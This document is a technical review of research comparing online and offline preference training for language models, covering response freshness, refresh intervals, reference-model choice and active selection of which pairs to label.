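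*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task of summarising Reddit posts. Both arms used DPO with identical settings and the same number of updates, and each result covers three random seeds. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same labels as the offline arm. It ranked 25 responses per prompt, and the online arm trained on the best and the worst. Online training clearly won, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, again with no new human labels.

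This result is strange if preference training works by extracting information from labels. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training labels do, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two arms should reach the same policy if optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences. They doubt that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, and found that nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online arm barely changed its win rate.

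Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the labels, while offline DPO has to learn the more complicated skill of writing from the same data. Sampling then passes the rule on to the policy. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. This explanation accepts that fresh data has an effect, and it implies that the effect should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

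The two arms still differed in one way besides freshness, because the online pairs were the best and worst of 25 responses and so contrasted more than ordinary pairs. Another run suggests that this mattered little. Its offline pairs all came from the starting policy and were labelled by GPT-4o. Online training from the same policy did about as well as offline training, despite the wider contrasts. However, GPT-4o's labels were probably better than the reward model's, which may have offset the effect of the wider contrasts. Sampling new responses from the offline-trained policy and training on them raised the win rate further.

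### Replaying an online run out of order

An online run also collects a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains, and that alone might explain its advantage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and label from an online run and trained a new policy on them with the offline algorithm. When the data stayed in its original order, training reproduced the online run, because the new policy started from the same weights and got the same data at every step. The two runs differed only by small numerical differences.

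The next experiment shuffled the record, so the new policy trained on the same pairs with the same labels, but at different times. Shuffling 4,000 batches at random moves each one an average of about 1,333 steps from its original place. On three of the four datasets, the shuffled record did little better than the ordinary offline data, but on Chatbot Arena it came close to the online run. Light shuffling did no damage, so the responses evidently don't have to be perfectly fresh.

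This is the cleanest evidence from these experiments that timing matters, because the responses, their labels and the number of responses all stay the same. But Tang and colleagues point out that shuffling also removes an online run's progression from weaker to stronger responses, so the policy may be trained on poor responses late in the run, which could set it back.

The effect of shuffling also depends on the loss. IPO and DPO are contrastive losses, which raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that only raises the winner's probability. The online run still beat ordinary offline data everywhere except on Chatbot Arena, but the shuffled record now matched the online run. A good response seems worth imitating whenever it appears, but making a bad response less likely helps mainly while the policy still produces it.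 This is probably why contrastive losses are more sensitive to timing.

Model size also matters. The gap between online and offline training persisted with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. But on two of the three tasks, training on the shuffled record came closer to the online result as the policies grew, while training on ordinary offline data improved more slowly relative to it. Even the largest of these policies is small by current standards. For today's models, exactly when a model sees each response may matter less than it did in the main experiment, and having the right responses somewhere in the data may matter relatively more.

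### Ranking responses and writing them

A policy trained with a contrastive loss can also act as a judge. Of two responses, its choice is the one whose probability training has increased more, relative to the starting model. If offline policies wrote worse responses because they had learned the preferences less well, they should also be worse judges.

Tang and colleagues instead found that offline policies agreed with the golden model on 60% to 70% of pairs in the fixed dataset, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate, so developers have little reason to expect that improving a policy's ranking of old pairs will improve its responses.

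Training can make the winning response less likely because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Suppose a policy starts by giving each response in a pair a probability of one in a thousand. Training could reduce the winner to one in ten thousand and the loser to one in a hundred thousand. The winner would then be ten times as likely as the loser, but only a tenth as likely as before. The lost probability would go to other responses, as in the three-response example of Xu and colleagues. In the experiments, the winning responses in the fixed dataset became less likely in every run, and the drop was steepest offline.

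The accuracy of the proxy preference models did matter in one respect. They reached 70% to 90% on their training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The online arm therefore used more accurate preference judgments than the offline policy could produce itself, which fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation. The proxy's accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the old data, so a run that never collects new labels can improve only up to a limit.

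### When fresh sampling matters

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed that the benefit of fresh sampling depends on how far the best responses are from those the policy already produces. They first tested this on a toy problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the true reward is known. Sampling more often from newer policies improved the result, and it helped much more when the reward peaked on sequences that the starting policy rarely produced.

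They then trained language models with artificial preferences about length. A reward model learned each preference from a fixed dataset and labelled all new responses, so fresher sampling used no extra preference labels. They varied freshness by changing how many responses the policy wrote before training on them, while keeping each update at 64 responses. If the policy writes 64 at a time, every update uses responses from the current policy. If it writes 256 at a time, the last of the four updates uses responses written three updates earlier.

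| Preferred length | Old preference data | Effect of fresher sampling |
|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Similar to the starting policy's responses | Faster learning and a better result |
| Close to the dataset's average of 203 tokens | Similar to the starting policy's responses | Almost none |
| As short as possible | 95% cut short, so unlike the starting policy's responses | Faster learning and a better result, with a larger gap during training |

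DPO showed the same pattern. When short responses were best, DPO on the policy's own samples learned faster than offline DPO and reached a better policy. When average-length responses were best, the two methods performed about equally.

Real preferences are more complicated, but they probably resemble the cases where fresh samples help. Annotators tend to favour longer responses than a model writes after supervised fine-tuning, so training has to move the policy some distance. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark with simulated human preferences. Fresher samples gave higher reward with both algorithms they tried. The policies were small, and the evidence about distance comes mainly from the toy problem and the artificial length preferences, where the researchers could control it.

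The size of the freshness effect therefore depends partly on the starting model. A developer whose model already writes roughly what annotators want would gain little from sampling new responses from it, however well the experiment isolated the effect of freshness.

### Better responses or fresher ones

After a round of training, a policy usually writes better responses than the model that produced the old data. The online arm then trains on responses that are both fresher and better, so quality could explain the gain. If it does, a developer could buy a fixed dataset of excellent responses instead of sampling new ones from the policy.

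Tang and colleagues took the final policy from an online run, which had a very high win rate, and used it to generate two new responses to each prompt. The golden model labelled these pairs, so the labels were as good as any in the study. They then trained the original model offline on these pairs. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the original model and no better than a policy trained on the ordinary offline data, whose responses were much worse.

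Two excellent responses may be too similar to provide much training signal, so Tang and colleagues also paired responses from the final policy with responses from the same run after 800 updates. This wider contrast didn't help, but pairing responses from the 800-update policy with responses from the starting model did. They conclude that at least one response in each pair should come from the policy about to be trained. High quality is evidently not enough if that policy would never write either response. The experiment doesn't show that quality is unimportant among responses the policy might write. In a normal online run, quality and closeness to the current policy improve together.

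The responses don't need to be high quality either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on pairs of responses from two weaker models, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's response as the winner and a 1.5-billion-parameter one's as the loser. Average performance on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. These responses were also stale, so the result counts against any claim that preference training needs fresh data to work. The policy seems to have learned from the difference between the two models.

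Another way to separate quality from freshness is to keep the data fixed and move the policy towards it. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with a model that handles images and text, using a public preference dataset collected for a different family of models. Ordinary DPO converged slowly. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winning responses before running DPO, training was more stable and avoided the slowdown. The responses were the same in both cases, so their quality can't explain the change, though the model also got an extra stage of training on good examples.

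*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on that family of open models, compares three ways of building preference pairs from one set of prompts: with both responses from other models, with one response from the 8-billion-parameter model about to be trained and one from another model, and with a mixture of the two kinds of pairs. GPT-4o judged all the responses. Including the model's own responses improved average performance over using only other models' responses, but the text doesn't give the size of the gain. Some of the other models, which included proprietary ones, were probably much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter model with no preference training. If so, the pairs that included the model's own responses led to better performance despite containing worse text.

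In each pair that *Tulu 3* calls "strictly on-policy", only one response is fresh, and only relative to the starting model. *3D-Properties* (2024) varied whether the winner and the loser were fresh or stale, separately, in DPO training on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Training was most stable and results were best when both were fresh.

The strongest support for the sceptic comes from newer models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for up to two rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback. The stale pairs were the dataset's own, and the fresh pairs came from the model in training. The small ranking model PairRM labelled the fresh pairs and relabelled the stale ones, so both arms had the same annotator. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

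| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One stale round | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One fresh round | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stale, then stale | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stale, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh, then stale | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

For Llama 3, fresh pairs did better in every comparison, and one fresh round gained three times as much as one stale round. For Zephyr, stale pairs did better at first, but fresh pairs did much better once the model had already been trained on one round of stale pairs. Phi-2 did worse with fresh pairs throughout, though its scores are so low that differences of under two points may be noise.

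Sun and colleagues argue that preference training has stages, and that a model needs diverse responses early on and good ones later. The quality explanation fits nearly as well. The Llama model had already been through thorough instruction training, and its own responses were probably better than many in UltraFeedback. Zephyr had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and its responses were short and weak. Since the model further along in training probably also produced better responses, the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

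It does show that fresh responses are not enough when the policy's own responses are poor. The experiment by Tang and colleagues showed that good responses also fall short if the policy is unlikely to produce them. *InCo-DPO* found the same reversal between lightly and thoroughly trained models. A developer with a weak starting model should probably begin with other models' responses and sample from the policy afterwards. Zephyr reached 33.3% with that order, against about 19% with two rounds of fresh responses.

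## How fresh the responses need to be

Most comparisons of offline and online training either never refresh the responses or refresh them after every update. A developer who pays people for labels has to work somewhere in between, because annotators can't label a few dozen pairs every time the model changes, and needs to know how much performance drops as the interval between refreshes grows.

### Dividing one label budget into rounds

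In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the same total number of labels over different numbers of rounds. Asghari and colleagues also tested collection in rounds, as their "periodic" arm. Xu, Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on about 10,000 preference pairs per task. With one round, the starting model generates every pair, and the method is ordinary offline DPO. With two rounds, the starting model generates half of the pairs and the half-trained policy generates the rest. They used a reward model in place of the annotator, and also to evaluate the finished policies by comparing their responses with human-written reference texts.

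The second round raised the win rate from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and from 82.2% to 89.1% on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with no extra labels. With a new round at every update (600 rounds for summaries and 150 for helpfulness), the win rates reached 89.5% and 93.5%. The second round alone therefore accounted for 47% of the total gain on summaries and 61% on helpfulness.

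Some of these gains also come from BPO's change to the reference model. DPO normally measures the policy's progress from the starting model, whereas BPO measures it from the model that wrote the pair, so the reference moves forward with each round. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has already raised the log-probability of one response relative to another by 20. If the annotator prefers that response, DPO with a fixed reference gives the pair a weight of only $\sigma(-0.1 \times 20) = 0.12$ in the update. With the reference reset to the current policy, the measured gap is 0 and the weight is 0.5, so the policy keeps moving in the same direction. A moving reference also removes the penalty on total distance from the starting model and limits only the step taken in each round, as Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference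 Learning*.

The two changes can be separated when the policy writes new pairs at every update, because Xu, Li and colleagues ran that arm with both kinds of reference. These are the win rates for DPO, averaged over three random seeds:

| Task | Offline, fixed reference | Fresh pairs, fixed reference | Fresh pairs, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 72.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| Helpfulness | 82.2% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
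| Harmlessness | 77.5% | 96.9% | 97.7% |

The arms with a fixed reference used equal numbers of labels from the same annotator, so the difference between them is the effect of freshness. Few other experiments allow this comparison. The effect was 5.2 points on summaries, 8.4 on helpfulness and 19.4 on harmlessness. Averaged over the three tasks, it was 11.1 points with DPO, 10.8 with IPO and 4.0 with SLiC. With SLiC on harmlessness, fresh pairs did slightly worse than stale ones, though the results varied a lot between seeds.

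On summaries, the moving reference added more than twice as much as the fresh pairs did. No arm combined two rounds with a fixed reference, so the 8.2-point gain from the second round can't be divided exactly. With a fixed reference, 600 rounds gained only 5.2 points, so at least 3 of the 8.2 points depended on moving the reference, unless two rounds work better than 600. On helpfulness, fresh pairs alone gained more than the second round did, so freshness could explain all of the second round's gain. These estimates are rough because the win rates for one and two rounds varied by two to four points between seeds in most cases.

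The reference effect seems to come from matching the reference to the model that wrote the pairs. Another possible explanation is that a half-trained policy is simply a better model to stay close to than the starting model. To test this, Xu, Li and colleagues trained a policy with BPO until it stopped improving, then used it as the fixed reference for a new DPO run. This strong reference didn't reliably help, and BPO still did clearly better. However, the same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results. A policy that drifts further can learn more of that model's quirks, which would count as improvements in the evaluation.

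Xiong and colleagues found a similar effect when they judged responses by whether the answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Three rounds of fresh data with a moving reference raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With a fixed reference, the same procedure reached only 79.9%. On MATH, a harder set, the model rose from 46.1% to 51.2% with the moving reference and to 48.0% with the fixed one. More than half of the gain on each benchmark therefore required the moving reference.

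### Responses that are a few updates old

When a model supplies the labels, the reason to train on somewhat older responses is to save computing time. In the simplest set-up, the policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and training waits until both have finished. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that one answer in a batch can take much longer to generate than the rest, which holds up the whole batch. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating and training at the same time on separate processors, but the policy then always learns from responses written by an older version of itself.

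Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how old a policy's responses can be before training on them works less well. They trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. In each cycle, the policy wrote $N$ batches of 512 responses and then trained on them one batch at a time. At $N = 1$, every response comes from the current policy. At $N = 64$, the last update in each cycle uses responses written 63 updates earlier, and the policy writes new responses only four times in 256 updates. A fixed reward model labelled all the responses, so the experiment tests the effect of their age, not how often to retrain the reward model.

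With PPO, the win rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $N$, with little difference between $N = 1$ and $N = 2$. When Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against distance from the starting model, all the runs lay on about the same curve. Delay therefore slowed PPO without changing the win rate it reached at a given distance. A run with older responses might catch up if it continued for longer, although the team didn't test this directly.

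How much delay hurt performance also depended on the algorithm. PPO performed best at $N = 1$, but online DPO lost much less as $N$ increased and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Online DPO samples two responses per prompt where PPO samples one, so the team also tried fine-tuning on the better of two responses. That method lost performance too, which suggests that the DPO loss itself makes online DPO more tolerant of delay.

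This seems to conflict with the shuffling experiment of Tang and colleagues, in which contrastive losses such as DPO were more sensitive to timing. The results may differ because shuffling moved the data further. At $N = 64$, a response is on average an eighth of the run old when the policy trains on it. Random shuffling moved each batch by an average of a third of the run, and moved many batches earlier, so the policy trained on responses it wouldn't have written until much later. DPO may tolerate a moderate delay well but suffer when the order is lost entirely.

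Delays harmed larger policies less. Long delays clearly hurt online DPO when the policy had 410 million parameters, but with 2.8 billion even the run at $N = 64$ came close to the best result. Enlarging the reward model did not reduce the harm from delays.

Fully asynchronous training, which uses responses that are one step old, didn't hurt performance. A Llama 3.1 chatbot with 8 billion parameters won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses under both synchronous and asynchronous training, and asynchronous training took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with asynchronous training and 52.2% with synchronous training.

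Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained up to three times on each batch of responses, which helps when generating or labelling responses is the bottleneck. With the extra updates, the two smaller policies reached a higher win rate from the same number of responses, but they moved further from the starting model to get there.

### Refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 updates

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested longer intervals on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closer to the models in practical use and had already had preference training. They ran DPO with new responses from the current policy every 1, 5, 10 or 100 updates, or never. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems. For general instructions, a reward model ranked the responses, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The first two columns of scores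 give accuracy on mathematics problems. The last two give results on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, judged by a version of GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o.

| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
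| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

For mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. The refreshed runs differed only within the margin of error, while the run without refreshes scored about five points lower on Math500.

For chat, the team found an interval of 100 updates too unstable with their settings. Their chat runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through them all in 32 updates, so at that interval the policy would have trained on each prompt about three times between refreshes. An interval of 10 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score only a little but the Arena-Hard score by more than seven points. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the refreshed runs as similar, and in their other comparisons the 10-update policy was within two points of the fully online one. The drop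 on Arena-Hard could therefore be a peculiarity of that benchmark and judge, but it leaves some doubt about whether chat models can go 10 updates between refreshes without losing performance.

The reference model complicates this experiment too, because in some runs it was updated whenever the generating model was. Part of the gap between refreshing the generating model and never refreshing it may therefore come from updating the reference. Online DPO on mathematics needed the reference updates, because without them the responses tended to become very short and the reward on held-out problems fell.

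Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms have more trouble with long delays, for a reason that doesn't apply to DPO. They estimate how to change the policy from the rewards of its own samples. If an older policy wrote the samples, the algorithm can correct for this by giving each response the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

As the policies move apart, a few weights become very large. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is a common measure of how much information the batch loses as a result. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 8.5, so the batch of 100 is about as informative as eight or nine current responses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates in REINFORCE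 and GRPO, two widely used algorithms of this type. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and also changes how the algorithm estimates whether a response was better than expected. It kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a simple method designed to train on older responses. The method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, with fewer samples. How stale the responses can be therefore depends partly on the algorithm, which researchers can improve. But a program can check the answers to these tasks, so the reward stays accurate as the policy changes, whereas a learned reward model can become less accurate.

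### Pairs that are too much alike

The freshest responses may not always be the best training data, even when a developer can afford them. The main evidence is that stale pairs had an early advantage for Zephyr and Phi-2 in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. They propose that a policy needs diverse pairs while it has learned little about the annotator's preferences, and high-quality pairs once it can write fairly good responses.

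Sun and colleagues also provide a test for which stage a model is in. It is based on a language model's agreement with an annotator, which is how often the annotator prefers the response that the model assigns a higher probability. To compare the current policy with the source of a fixed dataset, they pair one response from each and assume that each source assigns a higher probability to its own. The policy's agreement with the annotator is then the share of pairs in which the annotator prefers the policy's response. If the share is above one half, they recommend fresh pairs, and otherwise the dataset. They used 2,000 held-out prompts with two responses from each source, which took about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training over the full dataset.

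The policy's share was 0.62 for Llama 3, 0.23 for Phi-2 and 0.40 for Zephyr. Zephyr's share rose to 0.66 after it had trained on the dataset once. All four values correctly predicted which pairs would help more in the next round. The test also worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose share was 0.35. A round on the dataset raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.8 points, while a round on its own responses lowered it by 0.6.

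But the test can be wrong. After Zephyr had trained on its own responses, its share was 0.58, yet training on the dataset then raised its score by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for more fresh pairs. Llama 3, trained with the SLiC loss, had a share of 0.66 after a round on the dataset, and a round on fresh pairs then cut its score from 28.9 to 12.7. Sun and colleagues suspect that the loss caused this drop, because it didn't occur with DPO.

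The test measures only whose responses the annotator likes better, so its success doesn't show that diversity matters in the early stage. For that, Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment. They trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written both responses. For Zephyr these pairs are stale, but they are of higher quality than the pairs in UltraFeedback and less diverse. The gains in AlpacaEval 2 score were as follows:

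| Source of the pairs | First round | Second round, after one on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, freshness made almost no difference between the two less diverse sources. In the second round, training on Zephyr's own pairs beat training on UltraFeedback's by 9.5 points, but training on Llama's pairs, which were just as stale as UltraFeedback's, made up more than half of the difference. That leaves about four points for freshness, and this advantage disappears without the benchmark's adjustment for length, with win rates of 37.0% for the policy trained on Llama's pairs and 36.9% for the one trained on Zephyr's own.

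Sun and colleagues measure diversity as the difference in log-probability between the winner and the loser, so it describes the contrast within a pair, not the range of topics or styles. UltraFeedback compares responses from different models, whereas Zephyr's own pairs were two samples at a fairly low temperature, so they had little contrast. The early advantage of stale pairs might therefore shrink if the policy sampled more widely, for example by writing eight responses and comparing two that differ a lot. The experiment didn't test this.

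*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* supports the view that contrast matters. A Tülu 3 policy trained on pairs from two weaker models, one larger than the other, matched the official Tülu 3 model trained with DPO, scoring 0.4 points higher on average, although the official preference data had much better winning responses from strong models. Training on winning responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also raised the policy's GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points, even though that Llama was worse at GSM8K than the policy.

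A plausible reason is that the larger model's responses are better in consistent ways, so training can push the policy further in the same direction. Two samples from one policy differ mostly by chance, so a label on them carries a weaker signal. The result shows that stale pairs can match a resource-intensive recipe, but the experiment had no arm with fresh pairs and an equally consistent quality difference, so freshness might still have added something.

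### When a policy's own samples become too uniform

Late in training, a policy's responses to a prompt can also become too similar to provide much contrast. Xiong and colleagues trained their Gemma model to solve mathematics problems in several steps using a Python interpreter. They ran three rounds, each with about 20,000 new prompts. They collected 30 attempts at each problem and formed a preference pair from a random correct attempt and a random incorrect one. In the standard version, 20 attempts came from the current policy and 10 from the previous round's policy. In a second version, all 30 came from the current policy.

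The mixture reached 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH, against 83.1% and 49.5% with current samples only. The difference on GSM8K is about 11 problems out of 1,319 and could easily be chance. On MATH it is about 85 problems out of 5,000, which is less likely to be chance. The two versions diverged in the third round, when accuracy on MATH stopped improving with current samples alone but kept rising with the mixture.

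Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. Over the three rounds, the share of correct attempts rose from 47% to 76%, and the attempts became more alike. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, because a problem yields no pair if every attempt is correct. Suppose the current policy solves a problem 95% of the time and its predecessor solves it 85% of the time. Thirty attempts by the current policy have a 79% chance of including at least one failure. If the predecessor makes ten of the thirty attempts, the chance rises to 93%.

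The number of attempts had a similar effect. With the mixture, cutting the attempts from 30 to 12 barely lowered accuracy on MATH, but cutting them to 6 lowered it to 49.2%, about the same as using 30 current attempts. In the first round, only 60% of the problems had a correct solution to learn from with 6 attempts, compared with 92.5% with 30. A weak penalty on movement also did harm. It produced the largest gain in the first round but smaller gains afterwards, apparently because the policy lost variety too quickly to generate useful data for the next round.

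### The shape of the relation

In the experiments that directly vary the delay between generating responses and training on them, performance changes little when responses are slightly old and falls more clearly as the delay approaches the length of the run. For summaries, a delay of one step did not hurt performance, and longer delays hurt small policies more than large ones. For mathematics, performance held steady for delays up to at least 100 updates. For chat, it held steady up to 5 updates and perhaps 10, and training was unstable at 100.

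These numbers don't transfer directly to other training runs, because a higher learning rate makes each update change the policy more. Responses may be fresher after 100 updates at a low rate than after 10 at a high rate. The distance between the current policy and the one that generated the responses is probably a better guide to when to collect new ones. Developers can monitor this distance during training, as Huang and colleagues do with the effective sample size.

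Training on the freshest responses can even give worse results than training on less fresh ones. This happened with weak chat models early in training and, by a small margin, with a mathematics model late in training. In both cases, the likely cause is that two samples from the same policy differed too little, so adding some older responses or responses from other models may work better than refreshing less often.

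Someone buying human labels for summaries or chat should get a good part of the benefit of fresh responses from a few rounds of several thousand labels each. But the evidence comes from simulated annotators and from policies with at most 8 billion parameters. In BPO, some of the second round's benefit on summaries also probably came from updating the reference model rather than from fresher responses.

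## Experiments that change only which queries are labelled

These experiments measure the effect of active query selection on fresh data. The active and random arms both sample responses from the current policy and differ mainly in how they choose which responses get compared. Most of the experiments found a gain from active selection, but the broadest comparison found none, and random selection did better in more than half of its settings.

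### Choosing the pairs on which the policy is most confident

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed APL, a method that two later groups reran. APL follows the usual online DPO loop, with two responses per prompt and GPT-4 as the annotator, except that each round starts again from the original model and trains it on all the labels collected so far. This takes extra compute, which Muldrew and colleagues accept because they assume labels cost more.

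They tried two acquisition functions. One is the entropy of the policy's responses to a prompt, which they estimate from $N$ samples:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y^n \mid x)$$

The score is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. It also increases with response length, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A prompt with 200-token responses and an average log-probability of −1 per token scores 200, while a prompt with 60-token responses and an average of −2 scores 120. The second prompt scores lower even though the policy is less certain of each token.

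The other function is the margin between the implicit rewards of the two responses, where $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$:

$$m = |\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$$

APL picks the pairs with the widest margins, where the policy is most confident, whereas active learning usually queries whatever a model is unsure about. The reason is that the DPO update weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. As in the BPO example, a pair with a margin of 2 gets a weight of only 0.12 if the annotator agrees with the policy, against 0.5 for a pair with no margin. But if the annotator disagrees, the weight is 0.88, so the policy learns a lot from pairs it ranked wrongly.

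Whether the margin rule helps depends on how often the policy is confidently wrong. If it is wrong about half of the pairs with a margin of 2, their average weight is 0.5, the same as for pairs with no margin. If it is wrong about a fifth of them, the average falls to 0.27. By this measure, the rule beats a preference for close pairs only when the policy's confident rankings are wrong more often than right. The rule could still help in other cases, because the weight is only one factor in the size of an update, and two responses with a wide margin may also differ more in content. However, it also gives the heaviest weight to the annotator's mistakes on pairs the policy had ranked correctly. The rule has no effect in the first round, because the policy still equals its reference model and every margin is zero.

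APL raised win rates by 1% to 6% on average compared with random selection, in tests on a sentiment task and a summarisation task with models of about a billion parameters. These gains came from selecting the pairs with the widest margins. Filtering for the prompts with the highest entropy before applying this rule didn't consistently improve the results.

### A rerun with newer models

Oh and colleagues tested the hybrid on four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning each model on the preferred responses in the data, they ran online DPO for 625 updates, using about 10,000 examples per task and, unless noted otherwise, three random seeds. Both arms had the same label budget. In place of people they used several annotators: DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one with 8 billion parameters; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of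 GPT-5. Whichever model labelled the pairs also judged the finished policy against its starting model. The table gives the resulting win rates in percent, with random selection first and APL second:

| Task and annotator | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |
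| Harmlessness, Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 96.1 / 91.5 | 89.0 / 87.7 | 92.9 / 81.6 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 92.5 / 72.0 | 62.3 / 64.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7 / 43.9 | 74.3 / 63.1 | 77.3 / 62.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 45.9 / 53.4 | 42.6 / 61.5 | 53.0 / 56.0 |

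The fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on UltraFeedback prompts with GPT-5 annotators. With the standard, mini and nano versions, random selection gave win rates of 54.7%, 58.1% and 53.4% against the starting model. APL gave 49.0%, 51.6% and 49.1%, so its policies were about level with the starting model.

Random selection beat APL in 17 of the 27 comparisons run by Oh and colleagues, including all six with a GPT-5 annotator, and some of those gaps are far larger than the variation between seeds. These results are somewhat worse for APL than the paper's conclusion that it brings negligible improvement. APL also took 20.2 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds against 9 on one H200 processor, because it has to generate and score extra candidates. If people are labelling each batch, three more minutes of computing would matter less than the lack of a gain.

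APL's biggest gains came in settings where random selection sometimes failed completely. For Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa on harmlessness, random selection averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs at 96% and one at 29% would produce those figures.

Oh and colleagues also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether preference training damaged the model's general abilities. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver as annotator, its accuracy fell by 9.55 points under random selection (standard deviation 15.90) and rose by 0.06 under APL (0.36). The large spread under random selection again suggests that two runs lost almost nothing and one lost nearly 30 points. With DeBERTa as annotator, accuracy fell by 12.35 points under random selection and 0.39 under APL. These results suggest that APL may reduce variance when training is fragile.

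The evidence for that benefit is thin, since one failed run out of three can produce it, and the benefit doesn't appear in every setting. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points of accuracy on average with APL and gained 1.11 with random selection. With Skywork on the same prompts, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost over nine points under both methods. Some win rates also mean very little. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but by update 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver still scored them above the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time.

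### Whether a fresh pool leaves anything to select

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the quality of the pool. Responses from the current policy are already the kind it needs feedback on, and a random sample covers a wide range of them without extra work. They add that modern models learn most of what they need in pretraining, so preference training mainly adjusts style, and a broad sample of comparisons is enough for that.

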